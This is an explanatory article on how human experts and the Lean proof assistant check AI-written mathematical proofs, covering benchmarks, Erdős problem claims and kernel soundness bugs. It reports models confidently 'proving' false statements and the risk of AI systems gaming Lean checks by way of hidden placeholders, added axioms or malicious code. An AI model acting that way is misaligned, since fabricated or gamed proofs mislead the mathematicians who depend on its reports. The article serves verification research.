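Judges accepted 43% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. This is a poor estimate of how often the models could write a correct proof, because the team chose problems to get a mixture of correct and incorrect proofs. It aimed for problems that models would solve about half the time, and added harder ones when the models did too well.

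Luong and colleagues controlled the mixture more directly, choosing roughly equal numbers of correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect solutions for their IMO-GradingBench. Human experts had marked its 1,000 solutions from 0 to 7 while Google was developing its IMO system. With a pass mark of 6, 34.1% of the solutions passed, but a different selection would have given a different pass rate.

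Ma and colleagues did not balance their collection, ProofBench, in this way. It has 435 proofs, one by each of three models for each of 145 problems from six competitions. Five experts marked the proofs using schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Even the strongest models got 6 or 7 on fewer than 30% of the problems. That is lower than the pass rate for IMO-GradingBench, but it does not mean the ProofBench models were worse. Average marks by competition ranged from 3.09 on Putnam problems to 1.26 on problems from the US team selection test.

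Scores also depend on how familiar the problems are. Luong and colleagues had experts mark models' solutions to 30 advanced problems, 18 of them new and six taken unchanged from the 2025 USAMO. In July 2025, an expensive version of Grok 4 earned 76.2% of the points on the USAMO problems, which had been public for months, but only 11.1% on the new ones. Google's best system earned 69.0% on the USAMO problems and 61.1% on the new ones. The USAMO set is small, but Grok 4's much higher score on it suggests that the model had learned from the published problems or solutions.

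### Research problems

The problems in *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) are closer to those in First Proof. The current version has 77 unpublished questions by research mathematicians, ranging from hard oral exam questions to open problems. Ten models answered them with access to web search and mathematical software. Each question's author marked the answers from 0 for no progress to 3 for a full solution, without knowing which model had written them.

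GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, fully solved 49% of the questions and made no progress on 9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 46%, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 32%. Some of the scores are estimates from a statistical model, because not every author marked every AI model. The markers found signs of fundamental misunderstanding in 10% of all solutions.

Wrong solutions typically contained one false claim or extra assumption that made the problem much easier. Models presented it confidently, often as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes made the same error independently, so a mathematician who compares several models' answers could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

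A gap between answers and proofs may persist at this level. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on follow-up questions with a definite answer, which only some of the problems had. The correlation between marks for proofs and scores for final answers was 0.51, so final answers are a useful but rough guide to the quality of proofs. Scores on final answers have continued to rise. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 91 of the 100 research-level questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), where nobody marked the reasoning. The following month, First Proof's referees accepted seven of its ten proofs.

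### Asking for proofs of false statements

Contest problems are an imperfect test of honesty because a student or model told to prove something can assume that it is true. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had an AI model alter problems from 2025 competitions to make them false but plausible. An IMO medalist checked and refined the results, leaving 504 false statements.

One is the polynomial problem with its conclusion reversed, so the task is to prove that P has *no* nonreal root. P(x) = x² + 1 with k = 1 is a counterexample. No polynomial of degree 1 with real coefficients divides P, so the condition on divisors holds automatically, but neither root is real.

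GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested, but it produced "proofs" of 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek V3.1 did so for 70%. An AI judge classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250. On the problems that required proofs, GPT-5 "proved" the false statement 21.5% of the time if it could solve the original problem and 47.7% of the time if it could not. The higher rate is a bad sign for open problems, where nobody knows in advance whether the statement is true. These models are more than a year old, but *Beyond Benchmarks* reported in May 2026 that models still often claimed to prove false statements based on research papers.

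### How far the markers agreed

Three of the projects had more than one expert mark some of the solutions:

| Collection | Scale | Marked more than once | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | Correct or incorrect | About 10% | 90.4% |
| ProofBench | 0 to 7 | 41% | 87.5% within one point |
| IMProofBench | 0 to 3 | A small sample | About 90% |

The percentages are similar but measure different things. ProofBench counts marks of 5 and 6 as agreement, even though they fall on opposite sides of Grayzel's pass mark. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges who each labeled 43% of proofs correct at random would agree about half the time, so the 90.4% agreement is well above chance.

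Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this figure that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. They assume that judges err independently and are as likely to accept an invalid proof as to reject a valid one. But they report that most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error. If all disagreements arose this way, a single judge would have accepted about 8% of the invalid proofs. Errors that both judges missed would raise this rate.

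This differs from the studies of short undergraduate proofs, where mathematicians caught every outright mistake and disagreed over omissions. The judges here worked from written rules on what a proof could leave out, which would have removed some of those disagreements. They also worked faster than First Proof's June referees, who judged three or four solutions in two days. The 13 judges made more than 5,500 judgments in four weeks, or about 15 a day each. For most of the project, they could also see an AI model's list of possible problems. The team found no sign that this biased their verdicts.

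### Large samples of short proofs

Marking on a points scale is fast enough to allow large samples. A success rate of 49% on 77 problems has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 31 points on ten problems. Marks are also easier to compare than referees' reports when several models attempt the same problems and experts use the same marking schemes. However, the number of proofs can be misleading, because many may answer the same problem. IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 solutions to only 30 problems, so it provides little evidence of how models would do on other kinds of problem.

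Marking is fast partly because contest solutions are short and use a limited range of mathematics. Markers do not have to track down specialized papers, as referees did to catch many of the errors in First Proof. They also do not usually have to decide whether a result is new.

They also tend to have a correct solution to refer to, as at least some of First Proof's referees did. But even research mathematicians' own answers are sometimes wrong. Stump and colleagues corrected four of theirs during later rounds of testing, changing three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

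IMProofBench is a partial exception, because it describes 23 of its 77 questions as open. For these, the marker has no finished proof to compare with the model's. GPT-5 was the first to solve one of these questions, in December 2025.

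## Expert checks of AI solutions to open problems

Most of the markers and referees described so far had a correct solution to compare with, but nobody has one for an open problem. The evidence about how specialists check AI proofs of open problems comes mainly from announcements of individual results. These can show in detail what the checkers did and found, but not how often other such proofs would be correct.

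### Claims and objections on the Erdős problems site

Many of the cases come from a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of questions, some minor and some central to their fields. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started a website to track them. When Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* appeared, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

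A problem listed there as "open" may already have a published solution. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of the label as meaning roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten of the "open" problems.

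Since August 2025, users have been able to comment on each problem's page, where they post claimed proofs and object to other people's. Even an excellent mathematician can raise a mistaken objection. In November 2025, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted some progress he had made on Problem 1102 without AI. Terence Tao replied the same day that he had found a flaw, but van Doorn quickly convinced him that the argument was correct.

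On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2 Pro. Barreto believed it was the first time a language model had autonomously solved an Erdős problem that no person had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had now made this mistake twice and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

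This system works only if somebody reads the proof. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people who cannot verify AI output have begun posting papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI wrote and checked. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. A lack of objections to such a paper is no evidence that it is right. Price, who says he does not know enough mathematics to verify his results, relies on Barreto to help him find mathematicians who will. Their work on Problem 1196 led to a paper in May 2026 with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others as co-authors. Co-authors have more reason than a passing commenter to check a proof, because they share responsibility for it.

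The site's users have also developed guidance on raising confidence in an AI proof, which Tao keeps with his record of AI contributions to the problems. In February 2026, shortly before First Proof released its first set of answers, Tao wrote that much of this advice applies beyond Erdős problems. He particularly recommended formalizing the argument in Lean, which can provide extremely high confidence if done properly. But he warned that a Lean certificate can be worthless if an AI produced it without supervision from a Lean expert. The proof may add axioms beyond Lean's standard three or use malicious code. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that makes it provable on a technicality, particularly if an AI also wrote the statement.

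### Problem 728 and its trivial solutions

Sometimes the technicality is in the original question. Problem 728 is about factorials, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Roughly, it asks whether there are infinitely many choices of a, b and n for which

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

where a and b are each at least a fixed fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a chosen multiple of log n.

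As worded, the problem is easy to answer yes. If a = n, then a + b − n = b, so the products a! · b! and n! · (a + b − n)! are identical. With n = 100, a = 100 and b = 50, both are 100! · 50!, and a + b exceeds n by 50, while log 100 is about 4.6. The same choice works for larger n, but it doesn't help determine when factorials divide one another in less obvious cases.

One way to exclude these solutions is to require that the excess also stay below some larger multiple of log n. When a = n, the excess is b, which is at least a fixed fraction of n, so it eventually exceeds any multiple of log n.

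Tao wrote in January 2026 that Erdős had misformulated the problem, and that the site's users had reconstructed the intended version only in the last few months. This helps explain why nobody had published a solution. GPT-5.2 Pro solved the reconstructed problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on an initial attempt. Barreto then used Aristotle, an AI tool made by the startup Harmonic, to certify the logic. People found similar results with similar proofs, but no earlier solution. According to Feng and colleagues, Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work and appears to be inspired by Carl Pomerance's.

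The certificate showed that the proof was valid, but people still had to work out which question Erdős meant to ask and whether anyone had already answered it.

### Gemini's answers to 700 open problems

In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. Aletheia's AI verifier passed 212 of the answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians then examined those.

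| Group of answers | Number |
|---|---|
| Passed by the AI verifier | 212 |
| Definitely marked correct or incorrect by mathematicians | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressing the intended question | 13 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 31.5% were technically correct, and 6.5% correctly answered the intended question. Another 12 answers were ambiguous, for example because the problem was open-ended.

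The team deliberately checked some answers more carefully than others. Its members, most of whom did not specialize in the relevant fields, first narrowed the pool quickly to 27 candidates, accepting that some of their judgments might be unreliable. Specialists then examined those 27 carefully. Some of the 137 "flawed" verdicts may therefore be wrong. The team also did not grade the answers to the other 488 problems, so the study cannot show how many valid proofs the AI verifier discarded.

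Fifty answers were technically correct but missed the point of the problem. In some cases the website or Erdős himself had left something out of the problem statement. More often, a term had several legitimate meanings and Aletheia chose one that Erdős had not intended. The team had not given Aletheia the conventions explained on Bloom's site, so better instructions might have prevented some of these failures.

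In five of the 13 remaining successes, Aletheia found an existing solution in the literature. In four others, it found a correct solution, and people then discovered an earlier one. It also solved part of two problems and all of another two, apparently for the first time. The study's experts judged that none of these four new results would merit a research paper on its own.

Searching for earlier solutions was harder than checking the proofs. The team's count of new results fell from nine to four, partly because outside experts, and later the public, pointed out existing work. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem. None of the reductions was due to a mathematical error. Published counts can be out of date. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still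 gives an earlier division of the 13 results into five new solutions and eight existing ones.

Experts also disagreed about what a proof may leave out. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to Problem 1051, which justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". Four considered this standard enough, but the fifth marked the solution incorrect. They still disagreed after discussing it, and the team published a proof from a different run instead.

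Checkers may need to find out whether the original source stated a problem as intended, as with Problem 75, about infinite graphs. The site accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but that paper omitted a condition on the graph's size that he included elsewhere. Aletheia correctly answered the published question, and the team learned only from outside experts that Erdős had intended a different one. Another Google model produced a proof of a stronger version, but one step was invalid. The team repaired the proof by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. The repaired proof is valid, but its result is weaker than the original claim because it depends on this hypothesis.

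Joseph Myers observed in a Lean chat thread (Myers and Asher, 2026) that formalization could help AI systems separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would not help much in deciding whether they had proved anything interesting. A second DeepMind team had a similar difficulty, since its agent's Lean proofs could all be valid without each solving a whole problem. In May 2026 the team announced that the agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the nine statements come from seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of those seven. For part of Problem 741, the agent disproved the claim under one meaning of "density" and proved it under another, but the claim remains open under a third. It settled two of the three parts of Problem 12, and only a variant of Problem 138.

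### The unit distance conjecture

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart.

Placing n points in a row, spaced 1 apart, gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A large square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n. Shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes 1 gives even more. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², every point far from the edge of the original grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts these pairs 1 apart, and there are about 8n of them. Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in many more ways, which made the count grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n.

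He conjectured that one cannot do much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the count is less than n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model found a construction with arbitrarily large sets of points for which the count reaches n^(1+ε), for some fixed positive ε.

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture because he was familiar with the number theory it used. Litt writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that he soon convinced himself the proof was correct. In the same paper, he and eight other mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof with their comments. Bloom, one of the nine, called the original proof completely valid.

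This check differed from blind refereeing because OpenAI chose Litt and the mathematicians knew that an AI had written the proof. The nine did not all examine it equally closely. Timothy Gowers said that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment. The model had generated the mathematics in one attempt, but the mathematicians read a version whose exposition people had improved using OpenAI's Codex. The strongest evidence is the proof that the nine published under their own names, because they had to understand the argument well enough to rewrite it and other specialists can check the result.

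This proof was easier to check partly because it is short. A complete argument takes a few pages for someone who has had a semester or two of graduate number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer.

The new ideas are also concentrated in two lemmas. We can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more elaborate number systems, each of which forms a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions. In outline, the rewritten proof goes like this:

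1. One lemma shows that if a suitable lattice has enough elements of absolute value 1 in every coordinate, we can project a finite piece of it onto a plane and get many pairs of points that are 1 apart.
2. The other lemma uses the pigeonhole principle to show that certain number systems contain enough of these elements. (If there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole.)
3. Known theorems provide infinitely many suitable number systems, with more and more dimensions, whose lattices do not become too sparse.

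Specialists already trusted the theorems in the last step, so a checker mainly had to confirm that their conditions held. One theorem guarantees an infinite supply if a certain group has at most d²/4 relations, where d is the smallest number of elements that can generate the group. In the example that Alon and colleagues worked out, d is 5 and there are at most 6 relations. Since 5²/4 is 6.25, the condition narrowly holds.

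Nobody can check this counterexample numerically, by plotting the points and counting. Its exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for n raised to this power to be even twice n.

After reading the proof, Will Sawin improved the argument by using one prime number where the model had used many. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin later found an explicit construction with exponent 1.014114. The main criticism was about attribution, as it often was in First Proof. Melanie Matchett Wood wrote that the model's paper did not properly cite a history of closely related ideas. Two groups have also formalized the proof in Lean. One of them took two older theorems as given and compared their formal statements with the sources by hand, as *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes.

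### A review of OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results, in fields from geometry to quantum information, each with a Lean certificate. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is the main attempt to collect human checks of these proofs. It examines 18 assessments of individual chapters and reports no confirmed substantive error remaining in any principal result.

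This evidence is favorable but not independent. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki disclose that they organized and contributed to the review project they assess. The archive does not always show how much a reviewer relied on AI, and the 18 documents did not come from 18 independent reviewers. Chapters 4, 6 and 9 have only one assessment each. Specialists outside the project do not seem to have published a comparable set of reports, so most of the independent evidence comes from later research.

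The audit's most useful idea is to separate four outcomes that an ordinary referee report can blur together:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | The reviewer has established a false statement, an invalid inference or a violated assumption, or has a counterexample that others can reproduce | None survives in a principal result |
| Unresolved gap | The text does not justify a necessary step well enough for others to verify it | Possibly some steps in Chapter 8 |
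| Expository omission | A derivation is missing or too brief, but a reader can recover it without changing the claim | Chapter 10 calls an optimization "direct" without showing the steps |
| Verification incomplete | The reviewer did not check deeply enough to reach a judgment | Some of the estimates in Chapter 1 |

The label "Verification incomplete" describes how much the reviewer checked, unlike the other labels, which describe the proof. In Chapter 1, for instance, a reviewer independently calculated a central constant, about 0.6044, but did not claim to have rederived all the estimates. First Proof's June verdicts had no equivalent label, so a referee who could not check a step had to either pass the solution or treat the step as a fault. If referees recorded what they had not checked, another specialist could start with those parts.

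The clearest case is Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which is about how large a convex body can be if its center of mass is the only grid point inside it. Neither reviewer confirmed an error. One recommended minor revisions, but the other recommended major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified, with possible gaps, rather than averaging the recommendations, which would hide the reason for them.

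In Chapter 6, the mistake was in the review. The chapter is about games in which players who share quantum entanglement try to win many rounds. Let Wᵢ mean that they win round i, and let W̄ᵢ, with a bar on top, mean that they lose it. A condition in one of the lemmas says that, if they have won all the rounds in some set D, the average probability of *losing* one of the other rounds is greater than δ:

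average of P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) over the rounds outside D > δ

At least one of those rounds must then have a probability of losing greater than δ. Adding it to D multiplies the probability of winning every round in the set by less than 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the condition continues to hold, adding ten rounds this way reduces this probability to less than 35% of its original value.

The software that extracted the text from the PDF removed the bar, so the condition seemed to be about the probability of *winning*, which does not give the same reduction. An early review therefore reported that the lemma had the condition backwards. That objection was reasonable for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample to it. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

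A single missing mark can make a correct proof look false. Before reporting a suspected error, a reviewer should compare the formula with the original, particularly if the objection depends on a sign, an index or a bar. The same applies to AI reviewers that work from extracted text.

The small number of confirmed errors could also mean that the reviewers missed some. The AI reviewer in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reported nontrivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. Reviewers also have far more to check now. OpenAI's October release contains 372 families of results. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) analyzes only 38 of them and calls for experts to referee its assessments.

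### What later work adds

How strongly a later paper supports an earlier result depends on what it does with that result, and simply citing the theorem doesn't test it.

Reuse of a proof's method by other mathematicians is better evidence that the proof is correct, because they have to understand how the method works. Chapter 3 of OpenAI's volume constructs a group that is not sofic, meaning that finite permutations cannot approximate it in a certain sense. Francesco Fournier-Facio used the same technical criterion to obtain different examples, and Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom examined the mechanism and extended it. They would have had a good chance of noticing if a central step had failed, but they could still have missed an error in a part they did not need.

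A separate proof can support the conclusion even if the original argument fails. Chapter 4 refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says roughly that certain infinite groups can be recovered from the operator algebras built from them. S. Zhou independently found two different groups with matching algebras, which is enough to refute the conjecture. But Zhou's work does not confirm OpenAI's stronger theorem, which provides an infinite family of such groups.

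A stronger theorem can also confirm a weaker one. Chapter 7 includes a result about finding the point of an n-dimensional lattice closest to a given target. The result is that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a point whose distance is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible. Z. Song later proved this for factors up to n^(1/8−ε), for any small positive ε. When n is 100 million, n^(1/400) is about 1.05, while n^(1/8) is 10. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1.05 would also come within a factor of 9, so if no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of 9, none can guarantee 1.05.

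Sienicki and Sienicki consider this the strongest outside support for any of the ten principal results. The support holds only if the two papers use matching definitions and assumptions and Song's proof is valid. Even then, it would not show that every step in OpenAI's proof is correct, since a true theorem can have a faulty proof.

J. Liu studied when Ehrhart's inequality, the subject of Chapter 8, becomes an equality. Solving this separate problem does not fill the possible gaps in OpenAI's proof of the inequality. The reference site MathWorld has added several of the ten results to its entries, which shows that people have noticed them but not that anyone has checked the proofs.

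Zhou and Liu both used GPT-5.6 Sol, so their work is independent of OpenAI's project but not of its models. This matters because different models sometimes make the same mistake. The later work on unit distances is more reassuring on this point because Sawin and the other specialists reworked the argument themselves. Bloom and three other mathematicians also used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

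### Why announced successes give no error rate

Companies announce proofs that they believe are correct and seldom publish the failures. Tao made this point in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". Nobody can calculate a system's success rate without knowing how many problems it attempted. Calculating its error rate would also require knowing how many false proofs it produced and how many of those its developers caught.

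The Gemini study is a rare case that reports both the selected results and the larger set of answers they came from. It emphasizes the failures, on Tao's advice. If it had reported only the 13 successes, readers might have concluded that the system was highly reliable. But mathematicians found that 68.5% of the graded answers were fundamentally flawed, even though an AI verifier had already passed them. The announced results included no such proofs because people had removed the bad answers. The 68.5% figure describes a system from December 2025 and should not be applied to newer ones.

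Wood similarly noted that the unit distance result does not show all the times that AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, which many mathematicians know about only from personal experience. Collecting more announcements would not solve this problem. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 claimed solutions of open problems but does not treat the list as a definitive count, because some may turn out to be wrong or already known.

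Tao noted that companies announcing AI solutions often do not disclose the cost, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. These details matter for judging the AI system, but they do not affect whether the proof is valid. For example, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture would be just as valid if it had been the model's thousandth attempt at an open problem.

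A test is fairer when researchers choose the problems in advance and report every attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems for their difficulty and interest, and gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. A prerelease version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five in all. According to Epoch AI (2026), AI systems and people had together solved 17 of the 68 by October 29.

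This design gives a success rate, but it does not measure how often a model would write a plausible but invalid proof in ordinary language, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this with a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent papers. OpenAI's models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and an AI reviewer accepted 84% of them. Some counterexamples relied on loose wording, much as in Problem 728. One model offered a graph with a single vertex and called it a "literal counterexample". Specialists in many fields would have to read all 125 answers to find out how many were valid, and Jenne and colleagues left that outside their study.

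## Proofs checked by computer, and what people must still check

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on the proof and were 99% sure it was correct. Hales decided that only a computer could settle the matter. In January 2003 he announced a project to formalize the proof, meaning to rewrite it in a language that a proof assistant can check. The project took until August 2014.

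AI has made formalizing proofs much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's last theorem in September 2026, taking 11 days and writing some 13 million lines of code. By November, the company could do it in 30 hours. According to excerpts shared by skybrian, the mathematician who refused to read a 12-page AI-generated proof until someone wrote it in Lean got the Lean version four hours later. Someone who receives a computer-checked proof no longer has to read the argument to know that it is valid, but does have to find out exactly what the computer checked.

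### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013. The Lean FRO (Focused Research Organization), a nonprofit that he co-founded, now develops it. A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that for every natural number n (a whole number, 0 or larger), there is a k such that n + n = 2 * k. The second line is the proof term, which consists of a value for k, here n itself, and a proof that n + n = 2 * n. That proof uses `Nat.two_mul`, the library theorem that 2 * n = n + n, and `.symm` swaps the two sides.

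The kernel works out what the proof term proves and compares that with the statement. The term gives n as the value of k, so its second part must prove n + n = 2 * n. The swapped library theorem proves exactly this, so the kernel accepts the term. If the author had given n + 1 as the value of k, the second part would have to prove n + n = 2 * (n + 1), which the library theorem doesn't prove, and the kernel would reject the term.

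People usually write short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, instead of writing longer proof terms by hand. Lean's elaborator, which is larger than the kernel, turns these commands into terms. The kernel checks the finished term however it was produced, even if the tactics or the elaborator contain mistakes or an AI system wrote the file. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms".

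Most proofs also use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written and reviewed. Everything in it rests on three axioms, which are assumptions Lean accepts without proof. The first is that two statements are equal if each implies the other. The second is that a proof can pick a member of any collection that is not empty. The third is that when objects are grouped into classes, related objects give the same class. Mathematicians routinely use equivalent assumptions outside Lean.

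This procedure rules out the most common fault in First Proof's June round, in which a decisive step relied on a source that did not support it. In Lean, an author can use an earlier theorem only if it is in the library or proved in the file, and the kernel checks its exact conditions against what the step needs. The kernel would have rejected the step in ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 that confused "almost every" with "every".

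Formal proofs are long because they cannot leave anything to the reader. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one (Computational Complexity, 2026). The blog suggests that this factor is probably very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why people have formalized so little of that field.

### What to inspect after the code compiles

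When Lean code compiles, Lean has found no errors in the code that it processed. That does not always mean it has checked a proof. This line compiles:

```
def MyTheorem : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

Giving a name to a false statement does not prove it. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who claim to have proved something, covers this confusion between stating and proving. It also covers whether the build includes the file with the main theorem. If not, the project can compile without Lean checking that theorem.

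Such mistakes do happen. In a thread on Lean's chat server, someone who claimed a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2025 admitted rushing out the first version. This person wrote that a rebuilt version had no added axioms or placeholders and proved the hypothesis instead of only defining it. The hypothesis remained open until November 2026.

Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. How many a reviewer needs depends on whether the author is honest, meaning that the author may make mistakes but does not try to get around the system. Lean FRO groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attacks. This is a sensible precaution even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone, because a system that keeps changing its code until Lean reports success may stumble on a way to get that report without a proof.

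| Check | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Look at the check marks in the editor | An incomplete proof of the theorem itself |
| List the axioms | A gap in an earlier lemma, an added axiom, a calculation that the kernel did not check |
| Replay the stored proofs | A theorem that never went through the kernel |
| Compare with a trusted statement | A changed statement, definition or notation |
| Run several kernels | A bug in one of them |

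The check marks are enough for everyday work, when people trust the files they build on, but not for a stranger's proof. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that an author can write where a proof is missing. If a lemma's proof is `sorry`, a later theorem that uses the lemma still gets its check marks, because the kernel takes the lemma as given.

The check marks can also be wrong because of a flaw in the software around the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) has a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 giving check marks to a short, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's last theorem. The security company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was in a function for cutting up text, and a later version of Lean fixed it.

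To find a hidden `sorry`, the reviewer has Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. The list should contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones. If `sorryAx` appears, a proof is missing somewhere. Any other unfamiliar name is an assumption the author added. A false assumption such as 1 = 2 can be used to prove anything. If the assumption is a plausible but unproved lemma, the author has proved only that the theorem follows from it.

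An axiom with `_native` in its name means that the proof relies on a calculation done by compiled code. The kernel is slow at arithmetic and may take too long to check millions of cases, so Lean can instead run the calculation as an ordinary compiled program and accept the answer as an axiom. This is usually fine when a well-tested tactic does it. But the reviewer then has to trust the compiler and many pieces of library code as well as the kernel, and an independent checker cannot repeat the calculation because it has no access to the compiler.

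A Lean file can contain programs that run while the file compiles, and such a program could add a theorem to the stored results without sending it to the kernel. A tool called lean4checker catches this by putting the stored proofs through the kernel again. It can't protect against a program that damages the computer's copy of Lean or deliberately stores corrupted files.

To check submitted proofs, Lean FRO recommends comparator, which it launched in June 2026. Someone the reviewer trusts first writes a file containing the statement to be proved, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, where any programs in it can do no harm, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the submitted statement and every definition it depends on match the trusted file. It also checks the axioms and runs the kernel on the exported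 proof. In its strictest mode, it runs several kernels.

Mathematicians had anticipated this need. In December 2025, in a Lean chat thread, Jason Rute urged the community to test comparator thoroughly so that it would be ready when somebody needed it. Rute also wanted clear documentation of what the community expects from people who claim a theorem, and agreed formal versions of the theorems they are likely to claim.

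### Bugs in the kernels

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a false statement. In principle, the kernel's acceptance then guarantees nothing, because a proof of one false statement can be turned into a proof of any other.

Lean FRO fixed two soundness bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a proof could exploit this bug only by running a malicious program alongside the kernel, so comparator was not affected. The other bug was worse because a proof could exploit it even when the reviewer used comparator, as Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains.

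The second bug came to light through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar published on July 25 and AI had helped to produce. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The supposed disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. De Moura's account, excerpted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of getting a short example of the bug on July 28.

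The usual protection against such bugs is to check a proof with kernels that different people have written in different programming languages. According to the Hindustan Times, a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. The false disproof also passed an old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. That version had a different bug, which let it accept the part of the proof that Lean's kernel never checked. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug a week earlier.

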